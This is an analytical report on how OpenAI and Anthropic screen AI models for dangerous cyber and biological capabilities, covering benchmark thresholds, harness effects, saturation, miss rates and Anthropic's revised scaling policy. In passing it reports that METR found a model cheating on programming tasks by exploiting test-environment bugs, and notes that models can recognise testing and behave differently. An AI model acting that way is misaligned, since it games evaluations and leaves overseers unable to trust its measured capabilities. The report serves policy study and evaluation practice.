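OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, gave a High rating to one of the company's Instant models for the first time, in both cybersecurity and biology and chemistry. In July OpenAI did the same for the whole GPT-5.6 family, which consists of the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the three. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), smaller and faster members of a model family had never received a High rating in any category before. (OpenAI presumably doesn't count the Instant model as a smaller member of a family.)

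The card gives the indicative thresholds that OpenAI left out of its framework. Several are based on human experts' scores. The 31% threshold in virology, for example, is the estimated score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

| Biology test | Level it is meant to detect | Indicative threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 31% | 55.5% (Sol) |
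| Errors in published laboratory protocols | High | 54% | 43.5% (Sol) |
| Tacit knowledge, such as unpublished tricks of the trade | High | 80% | 84.1% (Terra) |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | High | 36.4% | 48.0% (Sol) |
| Predicting how well a modified virus shell will package | Critical | 0.600 | 0.529 (Sol) |
| Predicting which proteins will bind | Critical | 30% | 7.6% (Sol) |
| Designing DNA that binds to a given protein | Critical | 90% | 13.7% (Sol) |

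OpenAI's framework did not specify what should happen when a model passes some tests and fails others. In this case, results above the threshold on three of the four tests were enough for a High rating. OpenAI gave the rating as a precaution, although it suspected that two of those three tests had become too easy to distinguish between good models. It said laboratory studies with human participants might still change the conclusion.

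The cybersecurity result was clearer. OpenAI chose 63 hacking challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved, and all three GPT-5.6 models scored above the High threshold. Sol solved 96.7%, while Luna did better than GPT-5.4 but worse than GPT-5.5. A developer that exempted small or cheap models from testing would have missed that Luna crossed the threshold.

### What OpenAI tested only on the largest model

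To rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI gave Sol a large computing budget and had it search for flaws in widely used, well-defended software over several days. Sol found some promising flaws but did not produce a working exploit of critical severity. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below the Critical level and extended this conclusion to Terra and Luna because they were smaller and had scored lower on proxies such as the hacking challenges.

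OpenAI did much the same in biology. The card gives Sol's scores on the three tests of Critical capability but not Terra's or Luna's, yet the company concluded that none of the three models needed to be treated as Critical. The outside evaluations in the card, by SecureBio, Irregular, the UK AI Security Institute and METR, were also of Sol.

OpenAI had found that a strong model couldn't perform a task and assumed that weaker models couldn't either. This inference is sounder than Anthropic's for Opus 4.1, which needed a safety margin because the new model was slightly better than the assessed one. OpenAI's inference needs no margin, provided that the smaller model is weaker at that task.

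The largest model in a family will usually be the most capable, but it may not be the best at everything, so its comparison with smaller models has to hold in each dangerous field. On the tacit-knowledge test, Terra had the family's best score once OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. The test has only 60 questions, so a small lead may well be chance.

Any weakness in the assessment of the largest model also carries over to the others. METR found that Sol cheated unusually often on its programming tasks, for example by exploiting bugs in the test environment, and didn't consider the resulting score a robust measure of Sol's capabilities. METR had to rely on other evidence to conclude that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

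Anthropic used a similar comparison in July 2026, after dropping its 2024 screen. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed.

### Astra: precautions before the final rating

On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, although it had only a few days of new test results. It announced the decision the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), while still running benchmarks. The decision rested on expert assessments as well as preliminary evaluations, so an automated score alone did not trigger the response.

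Without waiting for a firmer answer, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI already required monitoring whenever models at Sol's level or above used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and it extended this requirement to any use of Astra with tools.

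OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, reports that the monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold at that point. OpenAI also disclosed a two-week pause in some of its training, but this is weaker evidence of how it responds to early test results, because the break-in at Hugging Face was another reason for the pause.

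Further testing supported the early warning. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second version of the test with 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better than Sol on those too, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-defended browser and, separately, gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI rated the model Critical.

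OpenAI added safeguards for Astra because it lacked evidence that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic's 2024 screen had the opposite default. One case is not enough to estimate how often such warnings would be false. OpenAI did not say who made the decision in any of its three announcements, so the Safety Advisory Group's role is unclear.

### Which models got less testing, and what the companies disclosed

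The models that got lighter treatment were either small steps beyond an assessed model or weaker than another model from the same company. Opus 4.1, for example, was an incremental update to Anthropic's most capable model. A company that improves its best model in small steps can therefore have a flagship on the market that has not itself had a full assessment.

Neither company published the measurement that put a model below its screen. Anthropic came closest by publishing detailed scores from its optional tests of Opus 4.1, but it left out the effective-compute figure that the exemption depended on. OpenAI announced a conclusion for Codex-Spark, and for GPT-4.1 it gave reasons after critics complained. It published far more about GPT-5.6 and Astra, which it rated High and Critical. Outsiders therefore have the least information about the models for which a mistaken exemption would be hardest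 to notice.

The record is also too small and selective to give a rate. If a company exempts a model without mentioning it, the case can't be counted. All of these cases come from Anthropic and OpenAI, so they don't show whether Google DeepMind relied on tests of a more capable model when it released smaller Gemini models, or whether Microsoft published screening results for its own models. Both questions remain open here, and the answers could change the pattern.

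## 2025 to 2026: how well a cheap test predicts a full assessment

When Anthropic and OpenAI exempted a model from full assessment, they assumed that experts with more time and better tools would also have found it safe. Every screen depends on this assumption. The direct way to check it is to give the same models both the screening test and the full assessment, then count how often a dangerous model scores low on the screening test. Several studies provide less direct evidence by correlating one kind of test with another across a small group of models, or by showing how much a single model's score changes when testers alter the set-up.

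### General ability and dangerous ability

A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put models in exactly the same order, and 0 when neither order helps predict the other. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, compares twelve language models on their hazardous knowledge of biology and chemistry and on the severity of the harm in their responses. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.469, with a 95% interval from −0.217 to 0.852, so the data are consistent with anything from a weak inverse relationship to a strong positive one. By the usual approximation, it would take about 18 models to distinguish a correlation of that size from zero.

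Small samples can also produce strong correlations that disappear when more models are added. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audits benchmarks of how safely AI agents behave, and compares the results with scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. One safety measure was specificity, the share of harmless cases that a model correctly recognises as harmless. Its correlation with MMLU was 0.85 across the first nine models and 0.16 across twenty. The usual 95% interval around the first figure, about 0.43 to 0.97, excludes 0.16, so even a reader who allowed for the small sample would have been misled.

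The choice of measure mattered as much as the number of models. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to harmful and harmless cases, and its correlation with MMLU stayed between 0.66 and 0.82 when the researchers left out one organisation's models at a time. A developer that claims its screen correlates with danger should therefore say which measure it used and how many models it tested.

*PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety and their general ability, as ranked by users' votes on the LMArena website. The benchmark measures how likely a model is to take harmful actions, and a model can be capable of actions it rarely takes. The result is therefore a good reason not to infer a model's behaviour from its general ability, but it gives little evidence about whether general ability predicts dangerous ability, which is the question that matters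 for screening.

A general score can also hide differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down an index of general ability from the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but in software engineering Fable scores 167 and Astra 164. If a developer had fully assessed a model like Astra and then built one like Fable, a screen on the overall score would treat the new model as slightly weaker, even though it was stronger in the field closer to hacking. These gaps are small, so a screen that compares two models also needs sound estimates of uncertainty. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a revision that gives the index better-justified estimates.

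Scores from cheap tests can also be too high. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In a screen, a score that is too high leads the developer to run an unnecessary full assessment but lets no dangerous model through.

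### A jump in cybersecurity

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures cyber ability by the length of the tasks models can complete. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the newer models Claude Mythos Preview, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, "substantially exceeded" both trends.

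Even before the two new models appeared, the revision would have meant that a developer's safety margin set in November allowed for too little progress. Over six months, task length grows by a factor of 1.7 if it doubles every 8 months, but by a factor of 2.4 if it doubles every 4.7 months.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale of general ability. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Astra scored 166 thirteen months later, a rise of about 15 points a year. Compared with AISI's figures, this looks like ordinary progress, so it might seem that a screen on general ability would have missed the jump in cyber ability.

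The two series don't support such a firm conclusion, because they use different units. AISI counts doublings of task length and Epoch counts points, and a steady gain in points may correspond to a steady doubling of task length. They also cover different periods, and an average over thirteen months can hide a jump in the spring if slower months follow it. AISI's estimates for the two models are also very uncertain at the upper end, since only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more and the models solved nearly all of them. AISI could not tell whether it had found a new trend or an isolated jump.

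AISI's report also contains evidence in favour of screening. Using METR's data, AISI calculates that the length of general software tasks that models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. The similar rates suggest that programming tests are a reasonable early sign of progress in hacking, and probably a better one than an average that includes mathematics. They don't show that software scores would have picked out the right models for full assessment, because individual models can depart from both trends.

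### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra's best score was 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work.

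| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a developer sent every model that scored at least 70% to full assessment, Astra would fall below the threshold at every setting in the Standard harness and meet it at every setting in the other harness. The threshold is therefore useful only if the developer also specifies which harness to use.

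A developer can't solve this by lowering the threshold by a standard amount for the weaker harness, because the gap varies between models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, a gain of 25 points and nearly a tripling. Astra gained 37 points on a different set of games, but its score rose only 1.6-fold. OpenAI has an interest in settings that raise its models' scores, although ARC Prize's results for Astra support its explanation.

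Comparisons with a reference model are misleading if the two models use different harnesses. After Astra's release, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that the outlet's own launch coverage had done this. The comparison exaggerated the advance, which was from 7.8% to 62.7% in the Standard harness. Mismatched settings can also hide progress. Sol's 38.3% with the better settings is higher than Astra's 35.2% in the Standard harness without reasoning, so comparing those scores could make the stronger model look worse.

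ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter harness to show what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A screen for dangerous capabilities needs the second kind of result, since OpenAI already uses those features in its products and an attacker would have them too. Cost isn't a reason to avoid the Provider Adapter harness, since Astra's best run in it cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for its best run in the Standard one.

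Puzzle games aren't a test of dangerous ability, and the effect may be much smaller on a biology quiz, where a model doesn't have to remember what it did an hour ago. Long cyberattacks are more like the games in this respect. AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per task so it could compare results over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. In its simulated attacks on whole networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens and expects performance to keep improving beyond that.

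Outsiders often can't tell why two published scores differ. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons why OpenAI's results on a mathematics benchmark differed from Epoch's own: better scaffolding, more computing power during the test, or a different selection of problems. If a company published a screening score without these details, readers would have the same difficulty explaining why it differed from another score. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so a low score on any test is weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

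### How quickly a benchmark wears out

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote to challenge the best models. According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the set in July 2025. Epoch had suggested that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. By September 2026, Astra had scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no model had solved before. Epoch declared the benchmark saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

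| Model | Version of the problem set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | Original | About 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Corrected | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% |

The second and third scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. The total can therefore stay the same from run to run even though each run misses some problems the model can solve.

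The correction accounts for part of the rise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the institute corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. If all 19 had been impossible to get right, a perfect model would have scored 62% on the old set. The true effect was probably smaller, but such mistakes are dangerous in a screen because they cause correct answers to be marked wrong and make a capable model look weak.

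A rough calculation suggests that a benchmark can become outdated within months. If the odds of a correct answer grew by a constant factor each month, that factor was about 1.6, since the odds rose from 1:19 at launch to about 41:1 fourteen months later. At that rate, scores spend less than six months between 20% and 80%, the range in which a benchmark separates models best. After about eight months, the benchmark would no longer meet Microsoft's rule that the best models must typically score below 70%. The correction makes the pace look faster than it was, but even at half that pace the benchmark would need replacing within a year and a half.

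When models score near the top of a benchmark, a screen with a fixed threshold sends every strong model to full assessment, which is expensive but safe. A screen that tests for an advance over a reference model stops working, because scores can barely rise any further. Epoch keeps 41 of the corrected problems private. A score of 97.6% on those would be 40 correct answers, so even a far better model could gain only one more.

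A harder benchmark may have the opposite problem of being too difficult to distinguish between models. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved. Astra scored 3% and the other four scored 0%, even though those four are presumably not equally good at mathematics. For a screen, this is worse than saturation, because almost every model falls below any threshold a developer might set. The test also isn't especially cheap, at up to $300 per problem, or $20,400 for a full run.

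Tests of dangerous skills also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model saturates FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI-3 and the hacking benchmark ExploitBench. But a replacement test need not be so hard that current models score zero. On ExploitGym, another hacking test, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%, according to OpenAI figures reported by the programmer Simon Willison, which leaves plenty of room for both higher and lower scores.

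AISI's results show that a screening test can miss differences between models once they solve nearly all of it, as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did with AISI's long tasks. In the more demanding network simulations, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one attack in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, and became the first model to complete the other simulation. Ten attempts are too few to measure the gap precisely. The newer version also did better than the one AISI had tested before, so a screening result can go out of date without the developer releasing a new model.

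### Training compute as a predictor

A screen based on training compute does not depend on harnesses or saturated benchmarks, but it assumes that a model trained with less compute is less capable. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes an exception. GPT-5 very likely took less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, yet it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

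Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI put more work into post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training so productive that a developer could cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training achieve what previously took $200 million and $2 million, which reduces the total by a factor of about nine. Epoch warns that these figures are rough and that the saving varies by benchmark.

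A rule that exempted any model with less training compute than an assessed predecessor would therefore probably have exempted GPT-5. A rule that required full testing only after a fourfold increase in raw compute would have done little better, because Epoch found that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, despite being far more capable. Anthropic used effective compute to try to avoid this mistake, but measured it mainly in pretraining, before most of the new gains appeared.

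Epoch counted only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute probably rose. If a larger model produced some of a smaller model's training data, it isn't clear whether the larger model's compute should also count. Epoch also expected GPT-6 to return to larger training runs once post-training became harder to scale cheaply, so compute may become a better guide again. A fixed limit can still help identify very large models that need attention, as long as no one treats a model as safe just because it falls below the limit.

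### When a cheap test is enough

A low score on a preliminary test can still be enough to skip the full assessment if the two correlate strongly and the score is far below the level of concern.

A simple model shows how the two conditions work together. Suppose scores on both tests follow a normal distribution, with a correlation of r between them. Let s be a model's cheap score and t the danger threshold on the full assessment, both in standard deviations from the average. The chance that the model is dangerous is then

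P = 1 − Φ((t − r × s) / √(1 − r²)),

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. The table puts the danger threshold one standard deviation above the average.

| Cheap score | Chance of danger if r = 0 | If r = 0.5 | If r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 15.9% | 12.4% | 1.1% |
| One standard deviation below | 15.9% | 4.2% | Under 0.01% |
| Two standard deviations below | 15.9% | 1.0% | Under 0.01% |

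An average score on a screening test that has a correlation of 0.9 with the full assessment is about as reassuring as a score two standard deviations below average on a test with a correlation of 0.5. A developer can therefore use a wide margin to compensate for a mediocre test, as long as the test has some correlation with the full assessment, but it will have to send many more models to full assessment.

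The correlation also has to hold among the models the developer is screening. A study that includes models from several years will usually find a high correlation, because new models tend to be better than old ones at nearly everything, but a company mostly compares its new models with other recent ones. A correlation of 0.9 across a wide range of models falls to about 0.46 among models whose screening scores vary only a quarter as much. For a specialised model, the screening score may not predict the full assessment result at all.

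The margin must also cover errors in the test. A 10-point margin is too small if a better harness can add 37 points. Skipping a full assessment is therefore easiest to justify for a general-purpose model that scores far below a thoroughly assessed one, in the same harness, on tests in each dangerous field. It is hardest to justify for a new flagship that scores just below the threshold on a general benchmark.

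### An experiment to measure the miss rate

The number a developer needs is the miss rate, the share of dangerous models that fall below the screen (1 minus its recall).

To measure how well a screening test predicts a full assessment, researchers would fix the test, harness and threshold in advance, then give every model in a sample both the screening test and a full assessment. The experts running the full assessment shouldn't know the screening scores, because they might stop looking early if they knew a model had scored low. The sample should include small models, versions saved during training, and models with extra training in biology or cybersecurity, since screening is most likely to fail on unusual models. Versions of the same model resemble one another, so the researchers couldn't count them as fully independent.

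Finding enough dangerous models is the hard part. If the sample contained 20 and the screen missed 3, the estimated miss rate would be 15%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 38%. If it missed none, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. Ruling out a rate above 5% would take 59 dangerous models with no misses. Researchers could get a larger sample by lowering the danger threshold to a level many existing models have reached and by pooling models from several companies. The estimated miss rate would then apply to the lower threshold, and the screen might do better or worse at the higher one.

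*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes problems on which scientists lack a consensus from those where companies have yet to put agreed practice into effect. The miss rate involves both kinds of problem. Experts still disagree about what a good full assessment looks like, but a company can compare the results of its own screening and full assessment without settling that.

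A developer could begin checking how well its screening test predicts full assessment results without running new tests, because it already has both scores for the models it fully assessed. It can hypothetically raise the screening threshold, gradually, and see when a model that turned out to be dangerous would first have fallen below it. If a tiny increase is enough, the real threshold is probably too high. If it takes a much larger increase, that is some evidence of a safe margin, though only for models like the ones the developer chose to assess.

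## 2026: Anthropic replaces the preliminary assessment with scheduled reports

Anthropic described its screen more precisely than any other developer, with a defined reference model, a 4x threshold and a six-month limit, but dropped it in February 2026. The company now promises a report every three to six months on the risks of all its public models, however small their advances. Its rules on what it must publish between reports still include a looser version of the screen.

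### Why it became harder to rule out a threshold

Under the 2025 policy, a model reached one of the thresholds if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher working remotely. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold. But the company added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

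Anthropic had already decided not to rely on those assessments alone. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to publish a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model itself for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published one for Opus 4.6.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, a model reaches the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic has since revised the definition twice. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, the threshold is reached if either the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have much to do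 with automation. If AI normally improves ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would mean an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). No test of a single model, whether a quick screen or a full assessment, can directly measure a doubling in the speed of AI progress.

Anthropic wrote that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

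Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describes the same "grey zone" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post giving his own views. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

### Why these problems also affected the screen

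Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 doesn't mention the preliminary assessment, so readers can only infer why the company dropped it. The difficulties the announcement describes are mostly with full assessments, but they also weaken the case for preliminary screening.

The 4x allowance made sense only while the last fully assessed model was well below the dangerous-capability threshold. If Anthropic can't tell whether that model is below the threshold, it doesn't know how much further advance is safe.

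Anthropic could have tightened the screen, for example by lowering the 4x threshold to 1.5x. That would have required more full assessments just as the company was finding that they didn't give clear answers.

Its other reasons concerned what happened after a model crossed a threshold. Anthropic thought that one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the highest levels, and that pausing while competitors carried on could make the world less safe. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a commentary on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, the old policy also gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would have led to very costly safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky, too, felt there was "distortive pressure" on the company's risk assessments.

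He also argues that a rigid commitment does harm if the company has predicted the future wrongly, because staff may work to satisfy its wording and neglect its purpose. The three-month testing deadline in Anthropic's first policy had a similar effect. The argument is weaker for the 4x rule, which determined only when to look more closely and didn't require a pause or any particular safeguard.

### What a Risk Report covers

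Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report describes the company's models and safeguards as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. It includes every model publicly deployed on that date, so a small update gets the same formal coverage as a new flagship model.

The reports cover models that only Anthropic's staff use if the company determines that they could pose much greater risks than the models in an earlier report. The relevant risks are automated research and high-stakes misalignment, meaning sabotage by an AI system with extensive access to sensitive assets. The reports automatically cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

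In version 3.0, the rule for internal models also covered chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.4, an internal model that was much better at designing pathogens, but no better at research or sabotage, could be left out of the reports until its release. Neither version requires tests during training, whereas Anthropic's plan for its old screen was to track effective compute during pretraining.

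For each model in scope, Anthropic must report its capability and alignment evaluations, the results, and the safeguards in place. It then assesses each threat and the overall risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, "with appropriate justification". This is a small screening decision, because one model's analysis can replace another's. But Anthropic has to justify the grouping, whereas under the old policy it didn't have to publish its reasons for exempting a model.

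The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision. After a full assessment under the old policy, they had to share the findings with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before a release. Now they share a Risk Report "promptly" after approving it, and its publication isn't tied to any release. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks.

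A model can therefore be on sale for months before a Risk Report covers it. If Anthropic publishes a report on 31 March with a coverage date of 1 March, and releases a new model on 2 March, the next report isn't due until 30 September, almost seven months after the release. The longest wait under the old policy was similar, since a model that narrowly missed the 4x threshold could go without a full assessment until the six-month limit, and the assessment took about another month.

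### "Significantly more capable"

Only one clause remains of the preliminary assessment. If Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks without waiting for the next report.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
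| Compared with | The last fully assessed model | Models in the latest Risk Report | All models whose risks Anthropic has analysed in public |
| Standard | 4x in effective compute, or six months of later improvements | "Significantly more capable", with no figure | "Significantly more capable", with no figure |
| If the model meets it | Full assessment | Published discussion of how the model changes the latest Risk Report | Published analysis of the model's relevant risks |
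| If it doesn't | No further testing required | Coverage in the next Risk Report | Coverage in the next Risk Report |

The new standard has no numerical threshold, named tests or time limit. Anthropic could reasonably set the bar for a significant advance at twofold or at tenfold. The old 4x figure at least allowed critics to work out what the rule implied. The fixed reporting schedule partly replaces the old six-month limit.

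The reference model changed again between February and July. According to Anthropic's changelog, version 3.3, from 26 May, refined the approach to these updates on individual models. The changelog lists no such change for versions 3.1, 3.2 or 3.4, so the new wording probably dates from May.

Suppose Anthropic covers model A in a Risk Report, then releases model B, which is twice as capable on some measure, and analyzes B's risks in its system card. It then releases model C, which is 1.5 times as capable as B and so three times as capable as A. If Anthropic counts a doubling as significant, it must discuss C under version 3.0, because it compares C with A. Under version 3.4 it also compares C with B, and C needs no separate analysis because it is less than twice as capable as B.

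The change can only reduce the number of models that qualify, because a new model now has to be significantly better than every model in a larger group. This is sensible if Anthropic has just published a thorough analysis of model B, since repeating most of it for model C would add little. But the policy doesn't require the analysis of B to be thorough. Version 2.2 required a full assessment before a model could become the new reference, whereas now an analysis in a system card or any "other public artifact" is enough.

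The clause also requires Anthropic to have analysed the risks of chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment "or" automated research. Read literally, it would let a model join the comparison group after a public analysis of only one of these risks. Anthropic might then compare a model that had become much better at biology with one whose biological risks it had never discussed. The company may not intend this reading, and could rule it out by requiring a separate comparison for each risk.

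If each release becomes the reference for the next, models can advance in small steps without any of them qualifying for a separate analysis. The schedule limits this problem because the next Risk Report has to cover whatever models are on the market. Anthropic's 2025 commitment to sabotage reports avoided the problem by comparing every later model with Opus 4.5.

### What survives of the full assessment

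Anthropic now has to report evaluations for every model in scope, but it has relaxed the requirements for the evaluations themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set four criteria for a full assessment, and only two have a clear counterpart in version 3.4.

| Criterion | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat models | A compelling case that no substantial route to harm is left untested | A description of the threat models and how Anthropic chose them |
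| Evaluations | Strong evidence that the model lacks the dangerous skills, with checks for faulty tests | Evaluations and results for each model, with no required strength of evidence |
| Elicitation | Tests without safety training, and with resources that let researchers extrapolate to a realistic attacker | No specific requirement |
| Forecasting | An informal forecast of how results may improve before the next full assessment | No specific requirement |

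Anthropic could now publish a low score from a model trained to refuse dangerous questions, and no specific rule would require it to test a version without that training. Version 3.4 does contain a general promise to "put significant effort into investigating" the case for risk, which could include good elicitation, and Anthropic may still use all its old methods.

Anthropic must outline how it will monitor and reduce risks in future, but it doesn't have to estimate how far improved prompts or tools could raise a model's scores before the next report. Such an estimate matters because each report has to remain useful for up to six months.

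Version 2.2 also required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when this was in doubt. Now the company discusses in a Risk Report whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold, and no rule decides the doubtful cases. This change matters less for the simpler chemical and biological weapons, because Anthropic has promised to maintain or improve its existing safeguards against them. It matters more for automated research, where the company had just acknowledged that its assessments were becoming more subjective.

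The new policy is an improvement for small updates. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.1 voluntarily in 2025, but under version 3.4 it would have to include evaluation results for such a model in its next Risk Report. That makes it harder for a dangerous model to go unnoticed because it was only slightly better than the last one. For large advances, the written requirements are weaker than before, because Anthropic must now publish an analysis that could be demanding or brief, instead of carrying out an assessment that had to be demanding.

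### What outside critics said

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. They became more positive after studying it closely. They particularly welcomed the coverage of internal models, which can be dangerous before release, and wrote that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

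Critics of the new reports don't discuss the preliminary assessment, but their main complaint also applies to the clause that replaced it. They say Anthropic is "grading its own homework" because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a model that has reached the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic says this is because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review.

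Later versions partly address the complaint. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review, and it must approve the reviewers. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose every redaction in the public version. But in July the company also slightly narrowed its promise to share the unredacted report internally, from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 employees.

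In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, one critic said the change broke a meaningful promise and thought the new policy was less safe. Another argued that a company hasn't really committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky replied that people should expect a completely new kind of risk framework to change dramatically. Most of this argument was about the pause, but the objection about rewriting commitments also applies to the screen, since the 4x rule lasted only 16 months.

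None of the later changes gives outsiders a routine way to check Anthropic's decision that a new model is not significantly more capable. The annual outside review still covers only procedure, and the reviewers no longer have a fixed standard, such as 4x, to check the decision against.

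## Who decides, and how far the texts let testing be narrowed

Anthropic decides for itself whether a new model is significantly more capable than its earlier ones, and other developers also make their own screening decisions. It therefore matters who inside each company decides, and how much testing the company can skip while still following its own policy.

### Who applies the screen

In this table, "not stated" means that the text has no rule on the point for the screen, even if it has one for the full assessment.

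| Text | Who applies the screen | Independent of the development team? | Record of the result | Do outsiders see the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 (superseded) | Anthropic, with no role named. The Responsible Scaling Officer can order a full assessment | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
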